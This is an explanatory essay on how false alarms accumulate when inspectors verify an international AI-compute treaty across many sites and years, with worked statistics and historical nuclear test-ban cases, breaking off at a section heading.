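# False alarms in treaty verification across many sites and years

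## What a verification check decides and how it can be wrong

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process by which member states of an international agreement can assess each other's compliance. In the best-known case, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has sent inspectors to nuclear sites since 1962. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes the agency's aim as credible assurance, because absolute assurance is unattainable.

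Over the past few years, researchers have studied how governments could verify an agreement on artificial intelligence. Most start from the hardware, because training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialized chips, and chips are easier to find and count than data or code. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Governments have agreed to much less so far. In September 2026, China and the United States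 agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The verification tools are also unfinished. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today, though a few years of serious work might change that. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls for more research and testing.

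### What inspectors might check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include rerunning an operator's declared work. Five kinds of check come up often enough to describe here.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors confirm chip counts and locations by visiting a data center, counting the chips against the declared number and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. Seals and tamper-evident cases on meters and servers would show inspectors whether anyone had opened them since the last visit. Power records would let inspectors compare the electricity a site drew with the work it declared, and the modelling in *Detecting AI Training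 in Datacentre Power* (2026) suggests that one meter for a whole facility can pick up the roughly once-a-second rhythm of chips training in step. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that analysts could look for traffic that the declaration does not explain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses these taps at length. A verifier could also rerun part of a declared workload on trusted hardware and check whether the results match the operator's.

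For the purpose of error rates, a check is one comparison of evidence with a declaration or a rule, and it results in either an alarm or no alarm. The IAEA treats seal inspection as a yes-or-no test and often assumes, for simplicity, that such tests make no mistakes. Most other checks involve noise. Even rerunning the same computation often gives a slightly different answer, because computers round as they go, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition depends on how busy the server was at the time.

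Baker and colleagues think that operators can remove all such variation, for example by fixing the random seeds and switching to integer arithmetic. *DiFR* (2025) agrees that exact reruns work when the model, software and device are all held fixed, but notes that real deployments mix chip types and software versions. Unless an agreement requires every operator to use one standard setup, a rerun check has to tolerate small differences between honest runs, and someone has to set the limit on their size.

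### From a measurement to an alarm

No real agreement provides a concrete case, so this section uses an invented treaty, called the example agreement. Its members have declared 1,000 data centers, and inspectors check each one once a week for 10 years. At 52 weeks to the year, that makes 520,000 checks. These figures and the electricity figures that follow are round numbers chosen for convenience.

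Suppose the weekly check is on electricity use. Inspectors calculate from an operator's declared jobs that the site should have used 10,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) in the week, but the meter shows 10,250. The difference, 250 MWh, is the test statistic, the single number that the decision will depend on.

A compliant site will almost never show a difference of exactly zero. Meters have errors, hot weather makes the cooling work harder, and any formula that turns a list of jobs into an energy figure is approximate. So the inspectors need to know what differences to expect from compliant sites. Suppose past differences at such sites follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 100 MWh. The observed difference is then 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and a compliant site would produce one at least that large about 0.6% of the time. That figure is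 the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the party is complying. It is easily mistaken for the probability that the site is innocent, which also depends on how common violations are.

The check also needs a threshold, which the parties fix in advance. This week's reading would raise an alarm at a threshold of 200 MWh but not at 300. The IAEA uses much the same method when a nuclear plant's books and its measured stock disagree. It treats the gap as statistically significant if it lies more than two or three standard deviations from zero. If honest results follow a bell curve, 4.55% of them fall outside two standard deviations and 0.27% fall outside three. The electricity check looks only for excess use, so its corresponding figures are half as large.

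### Two ways to be wrong

A check can raise an alarm at a site that complies, or fail to raise one at a site that does not. The false-alarm rate, written α, is the probability that one check on a complying party raises an alarm. The detection probability is the probability that a check, or a set of checks, raises an alarm when a specified violation has occurred. The violation must be specified because large violations are easier to detect than small ones.

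Let the stated violation be a hidden training job that uses 300 MWh in the week, about 3% of the site's electricity. It shifts the whole bell curve 300 MWh to the right and leaves its width alone. The two probabilities then follow from the threshold:

| Alarm if the difference exceeds | False-alarm rate (α) | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MWh | 2.3% | 84% |
| 233 MWh | 1% | 75% |
| 300 MWh | 0.13% | 50% |
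| 400 MWh | 0.003% | 16% |

Raising the threshold lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection probability. Going from 200 to 300 MWh cuts false alarms by a factor of about 17, but the check then misses half of all such violations instead of one in six. No change of threshold can improve both rates, but better evidence can. If a more accurate energy model halved the standard deviation to 50 MWh, a threshold of 200 MWh would give a false-alarm rate of 0.003% and a detection probability of 98%. In the IAEA's terms, the check's reliability depends on how much the two curves overlap, and inspectors need more data when they overlap heavily.

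The IAEA chooses α before it runs its tests and keeps it small, typically around 1%, because staff have to investigate every false alarm. With α at 1%, the electricity check misses a quarter of violations of the stated size.

Checks also miss violations when inspectors don't look in the right place. The IAEA therefore calculates the probability of detection from the chance of selecting a defective item and the chance of recognizing it as defective. Its formula for the first says that if D of N items are defective, an inspector who accepts a probability β of missing them all should examine N × (1 − β^(1/D)) items. For example, if 10 of a data center's 1,000 server cabinets are missing their chips, an inspector has to open 206 cabinets for a 90% chance of selecting at least one of the ten, 67 for a 50% chance, and 23 for a 20% chance. These percentages are the IAEA's standard high, medium and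 low levels.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports measured false-alarm rates for a check on AI workloads. A probe clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip recorded the current, and a program split the recording into five-second windows and scored each one for how little it resembled the work the operator had declared. Kimpson set the threshold from separate recordings of declared work rather than assuming a bell curve. The threshold was the score that 5% of those windows exceeded, so α was 5% by construction. On another day's recordings the rate was lower, at 0.6% while the chip was generating text and 0.1% while it was idle.

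The trade-off in the table hardly appeared in this experiment. With α set from 1% to 10%, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, because the scores for training and for declared work were far apart. This is encouraging, but the experiment used one chip running one small model, and nobody had tuned the disguises to defeat this detector. An operator who tuned them would presumably try to bring the two sets of scores closer together, and then the choice of threshold would matter again.

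### Flag, inquiry, anomaly, accusation

People use the word "alarm" for at least four different events, so a false-alarm rate means little unless you know which of them it counts.

The least serious of these is a statistical flag, which means that a number has crossed a threshold. A person may never see it. At the 0.6% rate Kimpson measured, a chip that only generated text, as declared, would produce about 100 flagged windows a day out of 17,280. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows cross the threshold, which is a simple form of confirmation. With that rule, it raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. A single alarm is weak evidence for a rate, and the result is statistically compatible with anything from one alarm every hour and a half to one every two weeks. In the example agreement, each weekly check gives a single result, so the flag and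 the alarm are the same thing.

An alarm opens an inquiry, the technical follow-up between inspectors and operator. Baker and colleagues would begin with a simple request for clarification, since some anomalies have legitimate explanations. If that fails, they suggest a focused investigation of the site, with more frequent sampling than would be practical everywhere. In its own routine follow-up, the IAEA calls an inconsistency in a plant's records, or between the records and what its inspectors saw, a discrepancy. Usually within 60 days of an inspection, it sends the state a statement, not treated as an accusation, that lists any discrepancies and notes whether they have been resolved.

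An inquiry that ends without an innocent explanation leaves an unresolved anomaly. The IAEA defines an anomaly as an unusual condition that might result from the diversion of nuclear material or the misuse of safeguarded items, or an issue that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion about the state. Examples include questions that follow-up has failed to settle, refused access, and evidence of tampering with the agency's equipment. A significant gap in a plant's material balance counts as a possible anomaly immediately. An unresolved anomaly is not a finding of guilt, but the consequences can be heavy. For AI, Baker and colleagues describe inspectors reading an operator's code directly, which gives up confidentiality, and in extreme cases a demand that some or all of a country's AI computing clusters shut down during the investigation.

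The last step is a formal accusation of violation, brought before governments or the treaty's governing body. In the nuclear system, non-compliance means that a state has violated its safeguards agreement, and the IAEA's Statute provides for action by its Board of Governors.

The same number of errors can be trivial at one of these levels and ruinous at another, because each error does more harm at the higher levels and affects different people. A false flag uses a little computing time. A false inquiry takes up days of work for inspectors and engineers. A false accusation blames a government for something it did not do, in front of rivals who may have their own reasons to believe it. With the threshold at 200 MWh, the electricity check would raise about 23 false alarms in an ordinary week across the 1,000 data centers. That workload could be planned for if each alarm led only to a query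 to a site manager, but governments would probably not tolerate even one false accusation a week.

Waiting for near-certainty before acting is risky, because a state that knows its partners will ignore every ambiguous finding can commit many small, ambiguous violations that add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues raise this problem and suggest applying partial penalties, or applying penalties with some probability, before the evidence is conclusive. That would deter the strategy, but it would also penalize some complying states because of false alarms.

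## How small false-alarm rates add up

The electricity check's 23 false alarms a week are simply 1,000 complying sites times a false-alarm rate of 2.3%. The same multiplication works for any number of checks. If inspectors make N checks on complying parties, each with false-alarm rate α, the expected number of false alarms is

N × α

The average number of false alarms equals the number of checks times α, the chance that a single check raises a false alarm. If each check scores 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, its average score is α and the total score is the number of false alarms. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when false alarms are not independent. For example, suppose the only false alarms in weekly checks came from a fault in the energy formula that affected all 1,000 sites at once. At α = 0.001, the fault would occur one week in every 1,000, on average,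 and cause 1,000 alarms. The average would still be one false alarm a week, the same as if false alarms at each site were independent.

The chance of at least one false alarm is a different matter. A complying site gets through one check without an alarm with probability 1 − α. If the checks err independently, all N pass quietly with probability (1 − α)^N, which leaves

1 − (1 − α)^N

as the chance of one or more false alarms. Here dependence matters a great deal. For one week of the example agreement the formula gives 63%, but if the sites can only err all together the true figure is 0.1%. Whatever the dependence, the chance cannot fall below α or rise above Nα.

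| Checks counted | N | Expected false alarms, α = 0.001 | Chance of at least one | Expected false alarms, α = 0.0001 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, one year | 52 | 0.052 | 5.1% | 0.0052 | 0.5% |
| One site, ten years | 520 | 0.52 | 41% | 0.052 | 5.1% |
| All sites, one week | 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| All sites, one year | 52,000 | 52 | almost 100% | 5.2 | 99.4% |
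| All sites, ten years | 520,000 | 520 | almost 100% | 52 | almost 100% |

A false-alarm rate of one in a thousand is ten times stricter than the 1% that the IAEA typically uses, but it still produces 520 false alarms over the life of the agreement, or 52 a year. The first would probably come before inspectors finish their first weekly round, because the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% at the 693rd check. At a rate of one in ten thousand, the ten-year total drops to 52.

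That tenfold reduction also means more missed violations. On the electricity check, it requires raising the threshold from 309 to 372 MWh, which lowers the weekly probability of detecting the hidden 300 MWh job from 46% to 24%. Repeated checks make up some of the loss, because the formula for the probability of at least one alarm applies to violations too. If the job ran for ten weeks and the weekly errors were independent, the stricter check would have a 93% probability of catching it at least once.

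### Good years and bad years

When N is large, α is small and the checks err independently, the number of false alarms closely follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. Write λ for the expected number, Nα. The probability of exactly k false alarms is then

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). The probability of none is simply e^(−λ), and the standard deviation of the count is the square root of λ.

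At α = 0.001, the example agreement has λ = 1 for a week and λ = 52 for a year. In a typical year, about 19 weeks would have no false alarms, another 19 would have one, and the other 14 would have two or more. Roughly one week a year would have at least four. The yearly total has a standard deviation of 7.2, so about 95% of years would have between 38 and 66 false alarms.

A stricter check reduces the number of false alarms per year but makes that number vary more relative to its average. At α = 0.0001 the average is 5.2 a year. The chance of ten or more in a given year is 4%, and the chance of at least one such year in a decade is about one in three. Officials who saw a count nearly twice the average might well conclude that somebody had started to cheat or that a batch of meters had failed, when neither had happened.

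False alarms would also be spread unevenly among sites by chance. At α = 0.001, if every site complied for the full ten years, about 594 sites would have no false alarms, 309 would have one, and 96 would have two or more, including about 16 with at least three. An inspectorate that treated a second alarm as a sign of guilt would therefore suspect nearly a tenth of its compliant sites.

### Objects, kinds of check and frequency

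The number of checks is the number of objects inspected, multiplied by the number of kinds of check on each and the number of times inspectors repeat them. Any of the three can grow by a factor of ten or more while α stays the same.

The number of objects to check grows most obviously when those objects are chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that such estimates rest mainly on vendors' revenue and on outside analysts, and that the figures for China leave out smuggled chips. This count is easy to confuse with the total in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, published by The Decoder in January 2026. That total measures computing capacity rather than the number of chips, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.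 The number of physical chips matters for false alarms because each chip needs its own check.

One possible chip-level check is to verify location. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would attest to their location remotely, for example by measuring how long messages take to travel to and from servers around the world. Internet delays vary, so a correctly located chip could occasionally seem to be in the wrong place. If every chip reported once a day and the check raised a false alarm only once in a million reports, the 20.2 million chips would cause about 20 false alarms a day, or 7,400 a year. Reducing that to 52 a year, the level of the example agreement at α = 0.001, would require a false-alarm rate of about seven in a billion.

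Adding kinds of check also adds false alarms, and the increase is easier to overlook because there is usually a good argument for each kind. The tables by Koopmanschap and Barten contain 34 categories of policy, and a single one of the eight proposals they draw on lists up to a hundred individual policies. Some, such as caps on chip production, are rules that don't test anything, but many would require checks. Baker and colleagues add a check from nuclear practice, design information verification, in which inspectors would compare a building with its plans to look for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. They also suggest examining the records of companies that supply data centers with specialized components. If the example agreement ran five kinds of check a week at each site instead of one, all at α = 0.001, its ten-year total would rise from 520 false alarms to 2,600.

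If an agreement lasts for a time T and each object is checked once every interval τ, there are T/τ checks per object and an expected αT/τ false alarms. Halving the interval therefore doubles the expected number of false alarms if α stays fixed. Over ten years, the example agreement would have an expected 1,040 false alarms with twice-weekly checks, 3,640 with daily checks and more than 87,000 with hourly checks.

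The parties could instead halve α each time they halve the interval, which keeps the expected number of false alarms constant. But the check then becomes worse at detecting a steady violation. For example, the weekly electricity check at α = 0.001 could be split into two half-week checks with independent errors. A hidden job that uses 300 MWh over the week uses 150 MWh in each half, but the standard deviation of the error shrinks only from 100 MWh to 71 MWh. With α at 0.0005 per half-week, the chance of catching the job in at least one half is 23%, compared with 46% for the single weekly check. More frequent checks can detect a violation sooner, though, and they suit violations that are short and intense.

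Continuous monitoring greatly increases the number of comparisons, often without anyone having decided to make more checks. Kimpson's power monitor scores a new window every five seconds, or 6.3 million windows a year. One such monitor on the main meter of each site in the example agreement would make 6.3 billion comparisons a year, about 120,000 times as many as the weekly check. At α = 0.001 per window, 6.3 million of them would cross the threshold at sites that were complying. Kimpson's three-of-five rule exists partly for this reason. An engineer might later shorten the window to one second to get a faster response, which would multiply the comparisons by five. Diplomats would probably never hear of the change, because it looks like a software setting. Industry growth also adds false alarms, because the error rate per chip stays fixed while operators install more chips.

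A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without its unit. A rate of one in a thousand is a very demanding standard if it applies per site per year, but a very loose one if it applies per five-second window. Negotiators would do better to write into the agreement the yearly total of false alarms that governments decide they can tolerate, and to derive α, the rate per check, from that total whenever the number of checks changes.

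### Searching for undeclared data centers

The checks discussed so far cover declared sites and chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather base verification on these, by tracking chips from the factory onward, than rely on finding secret data centers. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, and a violator can now train a model across many small data centers instead of in one conspicuous building. But many chips left the factory before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten use a count of 20.2 million chips, of which Epoch AI could match 15.7 million to a company. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Inspectors would have to search for those, and false alarms are hardest to control in that search because the number of checks depends on how many buildings a country has, which the agreement can't reduce.

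Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of power, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The range is a 70% confidence interval and probably an undercount. Above 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000. Most of these data centers would presumably be declared. An undeclared one would be hidden among ordinary commercial buildings, of which the United States alone has 5.9 million (Parshall 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*).

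A satellite could identify a facility mostly by its cooling equipment, and more innocent buildings share the equipment that smaller facilities need. Koopmanschap and Barten consider three sizes. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs tall arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet fits into about 2,000 square meters. That combination is unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower, and rooftop models look different from the ground-mounted arrays. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, air-cooled chillers are enough, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same ones. Central chillers of all types serve 3% of commercial buildings, or about 177,000. At 100 H100-equivalents, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter shipping container with packaged air conditioners, a type found on 43% of commercial buildings, so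 a search that flagged every building with them would flag 2.5 million.

The evidence that satellites can detect the largest data centers comes from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. They caution that their 10,000-chip detection limit rests on this one analysis, so better methods might detect smaller facilities. Scher and colleagues put the limit for intelligence services at about the same size.

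These results concern missed data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten give no rate for the opposite error, mistaking a warehouse or a hospital for a data center, and a national search depends heavily on that rate. At an assumed rate of 1%, one pass over the 5.9 million ordinary buildings in the United States would produce 59,000 false alarms. The total would be 5,900 at 0.1% and 590 at 0.01%. Perfect detection of large facilities hardly helps, because there are so few. Even if all 1,325 data centers in the upper estimate were in the United States, undeclared and detected, about 98% of the alarms would be false at the 1% rate.

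To keep one pass to 52 false alarms, the classifier could err on only about one ordinary building in 113,000. To show that it was this accurate, testers would want to see no errors in a random sample of about 340,000 ordinary buildings. By the formula for at least one alarm, a classifier with exactly that error rate has a 95% chance of making at least one error in a sample of that size.

Repeated passes burden inspectors less than repeated weekly checks do. A hospital that resembles a data center in January will still resemble one in February, so the second pass mostly raises the same false alarms. Inspectors who keep a list of cleared buildings can ignore these, so most of their work comes from the first pass and from new construction.

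Parshall instead offers measured figures for a search through electricity records. The target is an "island", a cluster of chips that trains its own copy of a model and periodically exchanges updates with other clusters. The smallest island in the study has 16 H100 chips, the draft treaty's limit for unmonitored hardware. With cooling, it draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households. Parshall estimates that 943,000 commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, far too many for average load alone to identify islands. But islands also run day and night, so their load factor (average load divided by peak load) is close to 1, compared with around 0.5 for a typical business. Parshall's screen picks out buildings whose load factor exceeds 0.9 in the median month.

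Among 796 real buildings with average loads above 50 kW, the screen flagged six, or 0.8%. In a government simulation of the national building stock, it flagged about 7.5 of 492,000, or 0.002%. Fewer than 943,000 buildings nationwide can average more than 50 kW, so the first rate implies at most about 7,100 flagged buildings and the second at most about 14. Inspecting 7,100 buildings would take a major program, while inspecting 14 would take a few weeks. The simulation represents the whole country but may leave out the unusual equipment and operating hours of real businesses, and the measured sample is small and not random. An agency planning its staffing would be wise to start from the higher figure.

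Utilities have run searches like this with some success. To find cannabis growers who were stealing power, BC Hydro, British Columbia's power company, compared the electricity entering its local lines with the amount its customers' meters recorded. Parshall estimated that there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW, roughly as much as a 16-chip island. The company cut the theft by more than 80%. But because there were thousands of real thefts, many of its alarms were bound to be correct. The thefts also created a gap between the two sets of readings, which a treaty violator could avoid by paying the electricity bill.

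A careful violator would put the island behind the meter of a much larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the island, because a smaller host's power use would jump noticeably, and counts about 235,000 American sites that could hide 16 chips this way. Electricity records can't show which sites have islands, so inspectors would have to visit sites at random. The number of visits follows almost exactly from the IAEA's sampling formula. A training run of 10^26 operations, completed within two years, would need about 130 islands. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, inspectors would have to make about 2,600 visits a year, assuming they never miss an island at a site they visit. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13 islands, which would raise the number of visits to 24,000 a year. For comparison, the federal workplace-safety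 agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its ban lower still, at 10^24 operations. On Parshall's assumptions, two islands could complete a run of that size in two years, and inspectors would then need to make about 91,000 visits a year under the sampling formula. Random visits still require far fewer checks than a full satellite pass, which involves 5.9 million. If one visit in a thousand to an innocent site ended in a false alarm, the three programs would produce about 3, 24 and 91 false alarms a year.

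## How many false alarms governments can bear

Whether 20 or 2,000 false alarms a year is too many depends on how much harm each one does and on what governments would lose by missing a violation. A false-alarm allowance is the number or probability of false alarms that the parties agree to accept over a stated period. American and Soviet negotiators twice came close to writing one down in talks on nuclear testing.

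### What a false alarm costs

The easiest burden to calculate is inspectors' time. The electricity check in the example agreement would raise about 1,180 false alarms a year with its threshold at 200 MWh. If we assume that each inquiry takes five working days, clearing them would occupy about 27 full-time inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors in all, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). The paper adds that AI inspectors would be hard to keep, because existing inspectorates pay $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But even at a million dollars each, 27 inspectors would cost $27 million a year, which major powers could easily afford. If inspectors' time were the only burden, governments could put up with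 a great many false alarms.

The loss of secrets is harder to measure. Every inquiry into a false alarm reveals something about a compliant site to outsiders. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector who asks about chip use and network traffic could learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. The country can't take that information back when the alarm turns out to be false, and a rival with better tools may later learn more from the stored data.

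A false alarm can also start a dispute. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, quote a warning by the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes about "a long echo of alternating retaliations". One side penalizes a supposed breach, and the other treats the penalty as a breach itself and responds in kind. Chayes and Chayes thought this risk often outweighed the harm of overlooking a minor violation.

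A treaty's domestic opponents can also use false alarms against it. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, observes that opponents of arms control sometimes raised accusations in the hope of weakening agreements. They may still be able to use a false alarm after it has been cleared up. Sykes (1997), in *Anatomy of a False Alarm*, reviews the case of a suspected Russian nuclear test that never happened. Officials had leaked the suspicion to the press, and the correction got much less attention.

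Finally, inspectors who have found an innocent explanation for each of the last fifty alarms have some reason to doubt the fifty-first, and a busy office may close the inquiry early. This lowers the chance that anyone acts on a real violation, even though the check's calculated detection probability stays the same.

### Setting these costs against a missed violation

Let p be the probability that a site is hiding a violation, as judged before the week's evidence comes in. Let d be the detection probability, C_F the cost of a false alarm, and C_M the extra cost of missing a violation that an alarm would have exposed. The expected cost of one check is then

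(1 − p) × α × C_F + p × (1 − d) × C_M

Lowering the threshold raises both α and d, so the first term grows while the second shrinks. For the electricity check, the total is smallest if inspectors raise an alarm whenever the probability of a violation, given the evidence, exceeds C_F / (C_F + C_M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they should raise an alarm whenever that probability exceeds 1%. O'Neill states the same rule for accusations, that a government should accuse when accusing has a higher expected value than keeping quiet.

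Suppose that in any week one site in 1,000 is running the hidden 300 MWh job. The best threshold then depends only on the ratio of the two costs:

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Best threshold | False alarms a year, all sites | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 227 MWh | 610 | 77% |
| 10 times as high | 303 MWh | 63 | 49% |
| Equal | 380 MWh | 4 | 21% |

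The meters and the evidence are the same in all three rows, but the right number of false alarms ranges from 4 to 610 a year because it depends on a ratio that no instrument can measure. A false accusation does far more harm than a needless inquiry, so the two need separate allowances.

The threshold also depends on p, the probability of a violation, and should rise by 77 MWh if violations were ten times rarer. Better verification lowers p because it deters cheating. O'Neill gives an example with illustrative payoffs, in which a poor test flags 30% of violators and 20% of compliant states, and a better one flags 76% and 10%. When the inspected state knows about the improvement, the calculated probability that it cheats falls from 53% to 12%. The observer is better off overall, but a flag from the better test is less likely to be correct, at 50% instead of 63%, so a series of false alarms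 can result from a treaty that works.

In practice, governments are unlikely to agree on the inputs. O'Neill notes that a government will be quicker to accuse if it sees little benefit in a treaty and great danger in violations. Negotiators in the two historical cases skipped the harms and probabilities and bargained directly over a number.

### Three inspections or seven

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. Underground tests gave them the most trouble, because an explosion and an earthquake can leave similar seismic records. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* (Scoville, 1959) describes the network they recommended, with 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. Even with this network, up to a tenth of the disturbances as strong as a five-kiloton explosion would remain unidentified. Scoville thought these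 might lead to as many as 100 demands for inspection a year. Each unidentified disturbance would count as an alarm, and almost all would be false alarms caused by earthquakes.

The United States at first wanted to base the number of these events that inspectors could visit on scientific facts and detection capabilities rather than "a purely political decision", according to an Eisenhower-era statement in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents. But the number changed through bargaining. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, against an American suggestion of 20, then withdrew the idea in November 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev offered two or three again in December 1962. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the United States had already come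 down from between twelve and twenty to between eight and ten, and had hoped for a matching move. By April 1963 the American and British figure was seven, according to a joint letter from Kennedy and Macmillan to Khrushchev, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

Better seismology accounted for part of this fall. William Foster, who ran the American arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union and believed that intelligence might explain as many as half, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Official policy was then ten inspections, though Foster would have accepted six. At a meeting three weeks earlier, the Soviet negotiator Nikolai Fedorenko had asked him for specific values linking seismic station data to the size of the quota. Foster doubted that an exact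 relationship existed and said political judgments came into play, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. Fedorenko retorted that the Americans had just halved their own figure, so it could never have had a foundation.

A simple calculation shows how much the four disputed inspections would have improved the chances of detection. Suppose that 25 events a year remained unexplained, that inspectors chose among them at random, and that they always recognized a test site. If one of the 25 events was a nuclear test, seven inspections would have a 28% chance of finding it, and three would have a 12% chance. If six were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 90% with seven inspections and 58% with three. Foster's staff held that the Soviet Union could probably get away with one test or a few, but not with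 a meaningful series. Under these assumptions, even three inspections a year would have exposed a series of six tests more often than not. These figures overstate the chances under both quotas, though, because Scoville expected the radioactive debris to stay in a small volume deep underground, where inspectors might have to drill hundreds of feet to reach it.

Foster also objected that, with three inspections a year, the inspecting side would have to save one until almost the end of the year in case something suspicious happened in December, leaving two for the other months. Pooling the quota over several years would ease this problem. Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, suggested 15 inspections over five years for the whole Soviet Union and ten more for the Kurile Islands, which had 38% of the country's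 earthquakes and no important military installations. Yearly ceilings of four and three, respectively, would stop the Americans from using up every inspection at once and then leaving the treaty. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, an April 1963 newspaper report from Papers Past, mentions a Western offer believed to be for 30 inspections over seven years.

On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would permit no inspections (telegram quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*). The treaty the three powers signed in August left out underground tests (LBJ Library, 2025).

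The quota capped the number of inquiries however many alarms the seismographs raised, so the Soviet Union would have known in advance the most it could face. But the detection probability would have fallen in years with many earthquakes. A fixed false-alarm rate, by contrast, holds the detection probability steady and lets the number of inquiries vary from year to year.

### One or two slight breaches a year

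The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests. Weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, so a state that meant to comply might still exceed it. The Soviet side raised the idea of a "mistakes" understanding that spring, and FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* prints the result in full. The parties would not treat "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" as a violation, but such breaches would be a cause for concern, and either party could ask for consultations. The United States also told the Soviet Union that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

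American officials disagreed about the oral understanding that an American ambassador had reached in October 1974. Iklé (1976), the director of the arms control agency, complained in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that he had only just learned of it. He called it "too loose", predicted trouble with monitoring and with the Senate, and wanted tighter criteria with a formal Soviet commitment to them. The White House kept the wording, but Scowcroft, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, instructed the ambassador not to commit the United States to any particular size of permissible breach. The understanding went to the Senate with the treaty in July 1976.

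An allowance of one or two breaches a year was fairly tight. Scowcroft's memorandum let American designers aim for yields of up to 150 kilotons. If their predictions were as likely to be low as high, half of the tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons would exceed that limit, and four such tests a year would produce two breaches on average. A country that wanted to stay within the allowance had to aim lower most of the time.

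The understanding covered errors in predicting a yield, but not errors in measuring one from seismic signals thousands of miles away, which caused the long dispute. An unbiased estimate of a 150-kiloton test is above 150 half the time, and O'Neill notes that even an estimate of 200 might come from a test at the 150-kiloton limit. The signal also depends on the local rock, so the treaty provided for the exchange of geological data and the yields of some past tests for calibration. But neither country ratified it for many years, although both said they would respect the limit. In the early 1980s, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, the American government refused to ratify it without better verification. A White House report in 1987 listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations of arms agreements, and the Arms Control Association, a group that favored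 such agreements, disputed the list point by point. O'Neill includes the yields of underground tests among six items on which the two sides disagreed mainly about the facts.

The two countries had settled how many breaches to forgive long before better measurement made it possible to agree on what had counted as one. They ran experiments together, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts, and in 1990 they agreed on a new protocol. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, it added hydrodynamic measurement, which estimates yield from the shock wave in the ground close to the explosion. It also allowed on-site inspection of tests above 35 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

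### Why complying parties get punished

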